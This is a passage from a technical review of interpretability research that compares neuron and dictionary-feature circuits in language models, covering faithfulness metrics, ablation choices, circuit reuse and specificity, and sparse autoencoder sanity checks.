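The original claim that features gave smaller circuits than neurons depended partly on where Marks and colleagues measured the neurons and how they selected them. Arora and colleagues tested MLP outputs and MLP activations in the same model, so the difference between Pythia and Llama cannot explain the hundredfold reduction. It is still unclear whether MLP activations in Pythia-70M would do as well as features.

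The reduction still comes from the change of basis as well as the change of position. MLP outputs are just MLP activations multiplied by a matrix, so the activations completely determine the outputs. The same signal looks concentrated in one basis and diffuse in the other.

RelP has a different effect because it changes only which units the researchers select. They ran the final test on the original model, so a better attribution method can find a better circuit but cannot make a given circuit more faithful. The size of any circuit found this way is an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit with the same scores. The limit for neurons fell when the search improved. A better search for features could lower their limit too and reopen the gap, so equal sizes under RelP show only that the two searches did equally well.

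The findings largely carried over to Google's Gemma 2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, circuits of MLP activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Their results were close to those for dictionary features, whether the dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. The pattern was similar in the 9-billion-parameter model. Arora and colleagues describe neurons as "competitive" with dictionaries in these models, a weaker conclusion than the one they drew for Llama.

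A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and also removed connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80 per cent. The neurons can also be hard to interpret. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages, which makes sense for this task, but the automatic description of another high-scoring neuron concerned production processes in the chemical industry.

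At a coarser level, the neuron and feature accounts of subject-verb agreement are similar. The features in Pythia register the subject's number, carry it past the intervening clause and then promote a matching verb form. In Llama, middle-layer neurons register the noun's number and late-layer neurons register the verb's. But any model that solves the task has to use the subject's number to choose the verb, so the similarity is modest.

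Another experiment by Marks and colleagues still favours features. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could use gender to predict profession. A person then inspected the features in the classifier's circuit, and the researchers ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. Ablating 55 neurons raised it to only 75.5 per cent, even though the researchers had chosen these neurons using labelled data that the feature method did not use. The neurons were again plain coordinates rather than MLP activations, so repeating the experiment with MLP activations would show how much of the features' advantage remains.

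### Each basis sets its own test

A faithfulness test of a circuit is a deletion test on internal units, so the earlier concern about a same-basis advantage applies here. Arora and colleagues tested neuron circuits by ablating neurons and feature circuits by ablating features, but did not test either kind of circuit by ablating the other kind of unit. Such a test would be hard to design because a set of neurons does not correspond to a set of features.

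The scores also depend on the reference $m(\varnothing)$, where everything is ablated. With mean ablation, this reference is the same for MLP activations, MLP outputs, and dictionary features taken together with their error term. The down-projection is linear, so fixing all MLP activations at their averages also fixes the MLP output at its average. Fixing all the features and the error term at their averages has the same effect, because they add up to the output. The faithfulness curves for these three bases therefore start and end at the same points, and differ only in how quickly they rise as the circuit grows.

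If the units' contributions add up, a circuit's faithfulness is its share of the total contribution, and its completeness is one minus that share. A faster rise in faithfulness as units are added then shows only that the contributions are more concentrated, as with the deletion area for additive functions.

The reference does change when the circuit is in a different component. Ablating every MLP unit leaves the attention blocks running, and they may still carry some information about the subject. Ablating the whole residual stream removes that information too. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, which falls to 1 without the MLPs and to 0 without the residual stream. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 then has a faithfulness of 0.5 if it is made of MLP units, but 0.625 if it is made of residual-stream units. A faithfulness curve for MLP neurons is therefore not directly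 comparable with one for dictionary features of the residual stream.

Even within the MLP, the best neuron circuits use activations from before the down-projection, while the dictionaries describe the output after it. A closer comparison would use a dictionary trained on MLP activations, like the one Bricken and colleagues trained on 512 neurons.

### The error term

The dictionaries' reconstruction errors accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations. Marks and colleagues allowed circuits to include each error as a node, and Arora and colleagues did the same for errors whose attribution scores passed the threshold.

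An error node counts as only one node in the size of a circuit, but it is much larger than the others. In Llama, it is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes cannot be fairly compared with neurons, and they also report results without them. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that any circuit could reach. The model was less damaged when the MLP and attention errors were removed.

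In the other half of the test, ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task even when all the errors stayed in place. This suggests that the errors did not account for most of that performance. They may not carry the subject's number, but the model may still need them to run normally.

A neuron circuit needs no error term, because the neurons are the model's own activations. Counting a dictionary's error vector as one node therefore favours the dictionaries, so the node counts understate how well the neurons do in Llama, where the two perform equally.

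### How much faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

The choice of ablation can change a circuit's score even if the basis stays the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven earlier studies had used the same procedure. The studies differed, for example, in whether they ablated units or connections, what values they inserted, and whether they distinguished between token positions.

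Miller and colleagues' main case study was a well-known circuit in GPT-2. In a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the circuit identifies Mary as the recipient. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced activations with values from another prompt than when they used averages. They got higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole units, and the version that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100 per cent. The score also rose when they used more prompts to calculate the averages.

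An average score can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, the circuit's are 2 and 8, and the reference is zero. Both pairs average 5, so dividing one average by the other gives a perfect score of 100 per cent, although the circuit recovers 200 per cent on the first prompt and 89 per cent on the second. The GPT-2 circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Arora and colleagues also divide one average by another, so 200 neurons may not reproduce the model's behaviour on every sentence, despite the near-perfect scores.

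Knowing a model's algorithm does not always determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions. This connection seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another prompt, because the positions stay the same, but essential when they are replaced with zeros, which removes the position information. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no optimal circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation, meaning what replaces the original values. The replacement value also mattered in the partly synthetic networks that Geng and colleagues tested in 2026.

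The Llama result held in one check of this kind. Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment, replacing activations with zeros instead of averages and using circuits chosen without counterfactual prompts. The circuits built from MLP activations were still the smallest. With zeros, the reference is no longer the same for every basis, because a dictionary with all its features at zero still outputs its constant term. Replacing activations with values from individual prompts would be a useful further check, because this lowered the scores in GPT-2.

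### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Circuit size is weak evidence of whether two bases lead to the same explanation. A better test is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They grouped related features by hand and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Features for "capital" also promoted a group labelled "say a capital", which in turn promoted "say Austin". They also found a shortcut directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

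Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by setting each group of features to a negative multiple of its original activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features led to answers that were not capitals. In a more specific test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", as expected if the intermediate step determines the answer.

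Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. After excluding 12 neurons that were active on almost everything, they used RelP to find 257 that each contributed at least half a per cent of the combined score of the five most likely answers. They picked 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six clusters that matched the groups in Haiku.

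| | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Units | transcoder features | MLP neurons |
| Grouping | by hand, before the interventions | 23 of 257 neurons picked and grouped by hand |
| Main tests | inhibiting groups, swapping in other places | multiplying a cluster's activations by a factor from −4 to 4 |
| Parts left unexplained | reconstruction errors, attention patterns | the other 234 neurons, attention patterns |

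Steering any cluster except "state" changed the model's top answer, usually in the way the cluster's label suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" cluster also had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, switching the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them.

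The steering results are good evidence that these neurons influence the answer. The match between the six clusters and the six groups is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues already knew which groups they were looking for and set aside more than 90 per cent of the neurons. Some labels also fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". In a stricter test, people who had not seen the Haiku graph would sort all 257 neurons, and researchers would also steer random groups of neurons with similar attribution scores.

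Selection affects feature circuits too. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Marks and colleagues drew a readable agreement circuit for Pythia with 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. In both bases, the readable account covers much less than the circuit that reproduces the behaviour.

Researchers have less freedom to choose convenient labels when they study arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoder features that track the last digit of a sum. Arora and colleagues ran Llama on 10,000 additions and checked whether each neuron's attribution score could separate sums with a given last digit from all the others. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron whose score was higher for a random matching sum than for a random non-matching one at least 93 per cent of the time. As a control, they looked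 for neurons that tracked remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which have no special role in decimal addition, and found none with a strong signal.

The automatic descriptions did not reveal the neurons' role in the arithmetic. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 7, for example, was about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. An analyst relying only on the descriptions could have missed that the neuron basis contained neurons that carry out the arithmetic.

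### The same prompt in the same model

Haiku and Llama differ in training and weights, so their circuits could differ even if both studies had used the same kind of unit. The studies' agreement is also hard to interpret, because any model that reaches the answer in two steps must represent Texas somehow. A direct test of whether the basis matters would trace the same prompt through one model twice, once using neurons and once using features.

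Ameisen and colleagues say that their tracing procedure would also work with MLP neurons. They compared features and neurons in their 18-layer model only by setting weakly active neurons to zero and checking whether the model still predicted the same next token. Arora and colleagues point out that this omits the simplest comparison, which is tracing the same graphs with neurons in place of transcoder features. More recent tools extend the dictionaries instead. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for exploring features and circuits, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use learned features for the attention blocks as well as the MLPs, with the Dallas prompt as its example.

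The exploratory forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* appears to be the closest thing to a same-model comparison. Its author had previously traced transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B and could give at least a tentative interpretation to every active feature. The author then spent about 20 hours studying neurons in the same model. On the Dallas prompt, most neurons were active in patterns that looked random, but ranking them by activation difference times gradient picked out a minority that behaved more consistently across related prompts.

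Changing the top 100 of these neurons shifted the relevant logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In a test that transferred activations between prompts whose answers were Austin and Sacramento, changing a single neuron in layer 19 raised the probability of "Sacramento" from near zero to 15.4 per cent.

This still does not replicate the two-step circuit. The experiments changed neurons at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and a neuron there may promote the word "Sacramento" without representing California. The post also did not sort the neurons into groups equivalent to those in Haiku, so it cannot show whether the neuron and feature accounts agree.

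Gemma 2 2B would suit a full comparison because transcoder features are already available for it. Researchers could find "Texas" neurons and "Texas" features separately, then suppress each group and measure the activity of the other. If both groups represent the same step, suppressing the neurons should weaken the features, and suppressing the features should weaken any of those neurons that are in later layers. Either intervention should also make the model answer with the capitals of other states.

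## The same tasks at three sizes of unit

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task and still describe it badly. This happens when the model relies on different units for each example, so that no single list of units describes the task, or when it relies on the same units for every task, so that the list gives little information about any one of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani looked for both problems in circuits made of whole components, single neurons and, for one model, dictionary features. They found one problem in the component circuits and the other in the neuron circuits.

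### Reuse and specificity

The study covers six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Three of the tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and identifying who receives an object. The other three are sets of multiple-choice questions. One set is about the colours of objects in a passage, and the other two are an easy and a hard set from science exams.

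For each task, Li and Subramani took 1,000 examples and paired each with an altered prompt that has a different answer. For each example, they scored every unit and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. The neurons were MLP activations before the down-projection, and each model has between 229,376 and 350,208 of them.

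Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, $S$ is the task circuit and $n$ is the number of examples, then

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has 24 components. If 21 of them are in the task circuit, reuse for that example is 87.5 per cent.

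The specificity gap compares losses of accuracy on 200 further examples. Write $\Delta_A^B$ for the percentage points that the model loses on task A when the researchers set task B's circuit to zero. The gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A-\tfrac15\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B .$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 points, and removing the circuit for one of the other five tasks lowers it by 55 points on average. The gap is then 5 points, so the addition circuit matters only slightly more for addition than the others do.

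Li and Subramani scored the units with RelP, described in the previous section, and with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between the two prompts by its gradient, averaged over five points between them. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap, in percentage points, over models and tasks.

| Units | Attribution | Reuse | Gap, ablating with zeros | Gap, ablating with averages |
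| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

When the units are components, the circuit found for a task is stable but not specific to that task. Both results reverse when the units are neurons, and this happens with both attribution methods and both replacement values.

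### Why component circuits look alike

In the Gemma models, arithmetic explains much of the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG filled almost all of each 24-component circuit with them. Any two selections of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, so reuse has to be high and circuits for different tasks can hardly differ. RelP chose more attention heads in the two Gemma models, and its gap there was 13 to 14 points, compared with −1.0 to 1.1 points in the other three models.

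A gap near zero can also mean that the ablation damaged the model too much to reveal differences between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits contain between about 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. Ablating more than half of a model's MLP blocks would probably make it fail at most tasks, whichever blocks were chosen.

Components can be specific to one task. Li and Subramani also built stricter circuits from components that appear in every example, and ablated only those in one task's circuit but not in another's. Ablating addition's components in this way removed 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the ablation reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

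To control for the damage that any ablation would do, the study also compares each task circuit with random units of the same number and type. For components, this control can't always have worked as described, because the addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for a random set that should contain 24. The specificity gap does not use this control.

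### Why neuron circuits look different

Neuron circuits are easier to tell apart partly because they make up such a small share of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit has 2,242 neurons, less than 1 per cent of the total. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of units per example instead of the top 10 per cent, the neuron circuits grew and their gap fell to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and 14.8 with RelP.

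The cut-off may also help explain the low reuse. The top 10 per cent is more than 22,000 neurons per example, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the 22,000 probably have small scores, and their order could change between examples with little effect on the output. Reuse was much lower for neurons than for components at every cut-off. But even the smallest cut-off, 1 per cent, includes over 2,200 neurons, so it is unclear whether the few hundred most important ones recur.

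The neuron analysis also leaves out attention, so it changes more than the size of the units. This probably explains why one task, identifying who receives an object, has no specific neuron circuit. Ablating the neuron circuit for this task did not lower accuracy, and the best-known circuit for the task, in GPT-2, consists of attention heads.

### Dictionary features in Gemma 2 2B

For Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the experiment using sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each layer. They held the reconstruction error at its original value. The table shows the results with EAP-IG, with gaps given as percentages of the model's original accuracy.

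| Units | Number in the model | Average task circuit | Average reuse | Specificity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Components | 234 | about 23 | over 91% | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| Dictionary features | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3 |

Features behaved much like neurons. They were reused more on average, but most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Without addition, average reuse would be about 13 per cent for features and 10 per cent for neurons. Li and Subramani also tried a dictionary four times as large on three tasks and found similar reuse.

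The feature circuits were a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, but the selection rule explains at least some of the difference. On each example, only 10,700 to 31,100 features had a nonzero score, and the researchers kept 10 per cent of those. For neurons they kept 10 per cent of the whole model, so the neuron circuits for single examples were already about 8 to 22 times larger. A comparison at equal circuit size would show whether the tasks need fewer features than neurons.

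On the task of identifying who receives an object, ablating the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent. But ablating each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

If so, a prompt about Mary and a prompt about John could go through the same step with different features. The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked this way, with "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and "California" features in the Oakland one. The reuse score treats such features as unrelated, so a low score does not rule out a shared procedure. To find one, researchers would have to group the features by role before comparing examples.

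### Disagreement between methods

The attribution method also made a large difference to the circuits, and changing it altered component circuits more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task and model, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If each circuit had 24 components, these figures would mean about 9 and 17 shared components.

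For neurons, by contrast, the two methods' circuits for one task overlapped by 0.16, more than the average overlap between tasks, which was at most 0.12 in any model.

A difference between circuits in two kinds of unit means little unless it is larger than the difference between two methods applied to the same kind of unit. The reversal meets this condition. Reuse differed by about 10 points at most between methods, but by more than 70 between components and neurons. The specificity gap differed by less than 6 points between methods and by more than 20 between unit sizes.

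Faithfulness scores are not enough to tell which method found the right parts. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six discovery algorithms on the GPT-2 version of the task about who receives an object. Three gradient-based methods recovered 60 to 67 per cent of the 15 attention heads in the established circuit. A fourth method, contextual decomposition, scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests, but none of those heads were among its 15 top-ranked parts, 12 of which were MLP blocks. The heads may appear further down its ranking.

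By default, the toolkit defines an MLP "neuron" as a coordinate of the block's output, and users must select a different option to analyse hidden activations. Two studies could therefore both report neuron circuits without readers noticing that they used different bases. In Llama, circuit sizes in these two bases differed a hundredfold.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Even one method applied to one kind of unit can find different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the copying of repeated text, the behaviour associated with induction heads, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They divided words into four bands by frequency, added a mixed set, and extracted three circuits for each of the five sets, using fresh samples. Their method, ACDC, starts with the full network and goes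 through the connections between heads and MLP blocks one at a time, removing those that barely affect the output.

In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same set. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's samples. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own.

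Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band, at 0.366 compared with 0.385 in the largest model. But connections that ACDC had selected for only one set of words raised accuracy on the other sets by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that set, so the lower overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare words in a different way.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention and recall depended on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

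Another of their experiments is weaker evidence for a single mechanism. They swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words, and the model usually gave the other prompt's answer. They report results for the layer where the swap worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model. By that layer, the swapped vector probably contains the answer, however the model reached it.

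These results make it risky to infer that two circuits use different mechanisms because they contain different parts. If a neuron circuit and a feature circuit seem to differ, researchers first need to know how much two neuron circuits for the same task would differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test features inside components, so the equivalent figure for feature circuits is still unknown.

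One remedy, which Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose in *Certified Circuits*, is to run a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the neurons or connections that a large enough majority of runs select. They prove that, with high confidence, the selected units stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to a certain number of examples. A circuit can pass this test without being specific to its task. Gemma's component circuits would probably pass, since they contain nearly all the MLP blocks whatever the task.

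### Choices in extraction and comparison

Whether two circuits count as the same can depend on details that papers often leave out. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a formal proof language. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero. For each model, they took the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit.

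On prompts that both models solved, these sets of heads had an average overlap of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the selection rule broke ties by taking whichever head came first in the list, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, with the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.028. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was 0.163, and a random selection weighted by score gave 0.155.

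Random baselines matter just as much when the overlap is high. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but at 75 per cent sparsity random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

Some conclusions held when the units changed. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of their circuits. The ranking stayed the same whether they treated each head's queries and keys as one unit or two, though it changed when they set a much stricter limit on the loss a circuit could cause. The stable ranking is a modest result, because circuits found with different units could rank the same by size without having any parts in common.

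The test method also affects a circuit's measured accuracy. Researchers can test a circuit made of connections by keeping only those connections, or by keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, in the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of the connections common to all five sets of words was 85 percentage points higher with the second method.

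### Unit size and basis

Changing the size of the units, like changing the basis, changes the findings but not the model. It can also leave the total score unchanged. In Llama, for example, an MLP block's EAP-IG score is the sum of its neurons' scores, for the same reason that a change of coordinates preserves the total.

Changing the size of the unit differs from changing the basis because blocks are made up of neurons. An analyst can calculate a block's score from its neurons' scores alone, but needs the underlying displacements and gradients to convert scores to a rotated basis. Similarly, setting a block to zero is the same as setting all its neurons to zero, but setting a rotated coordinate to zero usually isn't equivalent to removing any set of the original coordinates.

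Findings at two sizes of unit can therefore fit together in a way that findings in two rotated bases often can't. Suppose addition uses a hundred neurons in a block and the colour questions use a different hundred. The block-level result shows that both circuits include the block, and the neuron-level result shows that they share none of its neurons.

Some of the reversal would occur in any network. If we treat the whole model as one unit, every example uses it, so reuse is 100 per cent, and every task has the same circuit, so the specificity gap is zero. With smaller units, examples and tasks can differ more in which units they use.

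The results for Gemma 2 2B suggest that the size of the units affects the specificity gap more than their direction does. Neurons and dictionary features are both small units but lie along different directions, and their gaps differed by only 1.4 points, while those of neurons and components differed by about 30. However, this is one model, and the features describe the whole residual stream while the neurons cover only the MLPs. A cleaner experiment would combine neurons into random groups of ten, a hundred and a thousand, do the same with the coordinates of a randomly rotated MLP activation, and compare the two bases at each group size.

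## Rotated, random and retrained dictionaries

A 2017 experiment on an image classifier compared a layer's own units with a random rotation of them. It counted the interpretable units in each and did not compare circuits. Later studies of learned dictionaries used two other controls. One replaced learned parts of the dictionary with random ones to measure how much training contributes, and the other retrained the same dictionary from a different initialization.

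### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Single units in image classifiers often respond to recognisable things such as lamps or wheels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) considered two explanations. Interpretable concepts might lie in most directions of a layer's activation space, so that a single unit is no more meaningful than a random mixture of units, as an earlier study had reported. Or training might align concepts with individual units, in which case most other directions should be harder to interpret.

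They tested this on AlexNet, an early deep network, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 256 units, each producing a map of activations over the image. For each unit, they marked the positions with the top 0.5 per cent of its activations across a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts. They then measured how much the marked area overlapped with the labelled area for each concept, using the Jaccard index (shared area divided by combined area, each summed over all images).

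A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since an overlap of 77 pixels is enough when the unit and the concept each cover 1,000. The layer's readability was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

Bau and colleagues then multiplied the 256 activations by a random orthogonal matrix and recounted the concepts that had a detector. The full rotation reduced the count by 80 per cent, and partial rotations reduced it by less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reports repeating the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets. The count fell in both.

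The rotation removes no information, and a network can still learn from the rotated activations. When Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch, accuracy was 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it. How easily single units can be interpreted therefore depends on the axes as well as on the information in the layer. For example, if one unit detects lamps and another detects wheels, a 45-degree rotation produces two coordinates that each respond to both.

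This is good evidence against the first explanation, but it compares the units only with random directions. A carefully chosen set of directions could still be more readable than the units, and dictionary learning tries to find such a set. Judging directions by a few examples can also mislead. In this study, a rotated direction for heads looked convincing in the images that activated it most, but it matched the labels less well over the whole collection.

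### Special axes in the residual stream

AlexNet's units form a privileged basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found coordinates with extreme values in a transformer's residual stream, which should not have a privileged basis, and suspected that the Adam optimiser caused them.

Adam can create special axes because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose plain gradient descent would step along (3, 1), whichever coordinates are used. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so it goes along (1, 1). In the sum-and-difference coordinates u and v, the same gradient is (2.8, 1.4). Adam again moves both coordinates equally, but this is a step along (1, 0) in the original weights. In one matrix-fitting experiment, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) found that a general rotation changed Adam's result by about a third of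 its size, while reordering coordinates or flipping their signs had no effect.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam also trains transformers less well when their whole parameter space is rotated. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides the most direct evidence about activations. It introduced a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before calculating their running averages, which effectively eliminated the extreme activations.

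It is less clear that these axes represent anything. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that ablating the extreme coordinates considerably lowers performance, which some researchers take to mean that they encode knowledge about the task. But an extreme coordinate also affects how the normalisation step rescales all the others, so ablating it could lower performance even if it represents no concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), dictionary features from the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet did not correlate strongly with any single coordinate. These results give little reason to treat the residual stream's statistically unusual axes as interpretable units.

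### Dictionaries with random parts

The same study found that dictionary features were easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues drew 100 of each at random, had Claude 3 Opus describe what activated them, and tested how well the descriptions predicted activations on new text. The features scored significantly higher on average. Most features were also not copies of neurons, since 82 per cent of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

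This comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from learning the right directions. To test that, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. In the first version, the feature directions were fixed and only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was trained. In the second, the encoder weights were fixed, and the autoencoder learned the directions and activation thresholds. In the third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

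The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had 73,728 features, with an average of 160 active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to recognise a concept, where chance is 0.5. In the editing test, the goal is, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and leaving other facts alone.

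| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The dictionary kept near its random start scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability ratings, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a random encoder, about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these standard scores are not enough to establish that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

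That conclusion seems right for the interpretability ratings, but the paper's claim that the baselines "match" full training is too strong. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. With only three seeds per condition, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

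The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has almost no chance of containing an arbitrary feature's exact direction, but an approximate match may be enough for probing and editing.

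Another problem with the editing score is that an edit that changes nothing should get about 0.5, because it fails the first half of the task and succeeds at the second. At one layer of Llama 3 8B, a partly random dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485 and the fully trained one scored 0.527, so the score barely distinguishes a good dictionary from a useless one at that layer.

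Features might still be meaningful in groups, even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the classifier use five features. In the Gemma layer above, accuracy was 0.849 with the trained dictionary and 0.797 with the best of the partly random ones. They describe gaps of this size as marginal, but this one is about 15 per cent of the trained dictionary's advantage over chance.

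Their synthetic test is clearer because they knew the correct features. It showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is largely wrong. They generated activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly those that were active most often. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input, recovered 43 per cent.

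Keeping only strong activations may explain part of the readability advantage that dictionary features have over neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer, treating positive and negative activations as separate units. The neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but less coherent over their full range. A fair comparison of directions should therefore use equally sparse units. The random directions in AlexNet were probably hard to read partly because nothing selected among them, whereas in Gemma a trained encoder selected about 160 of the 73,728 random directions.

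### Training the same dictionary again

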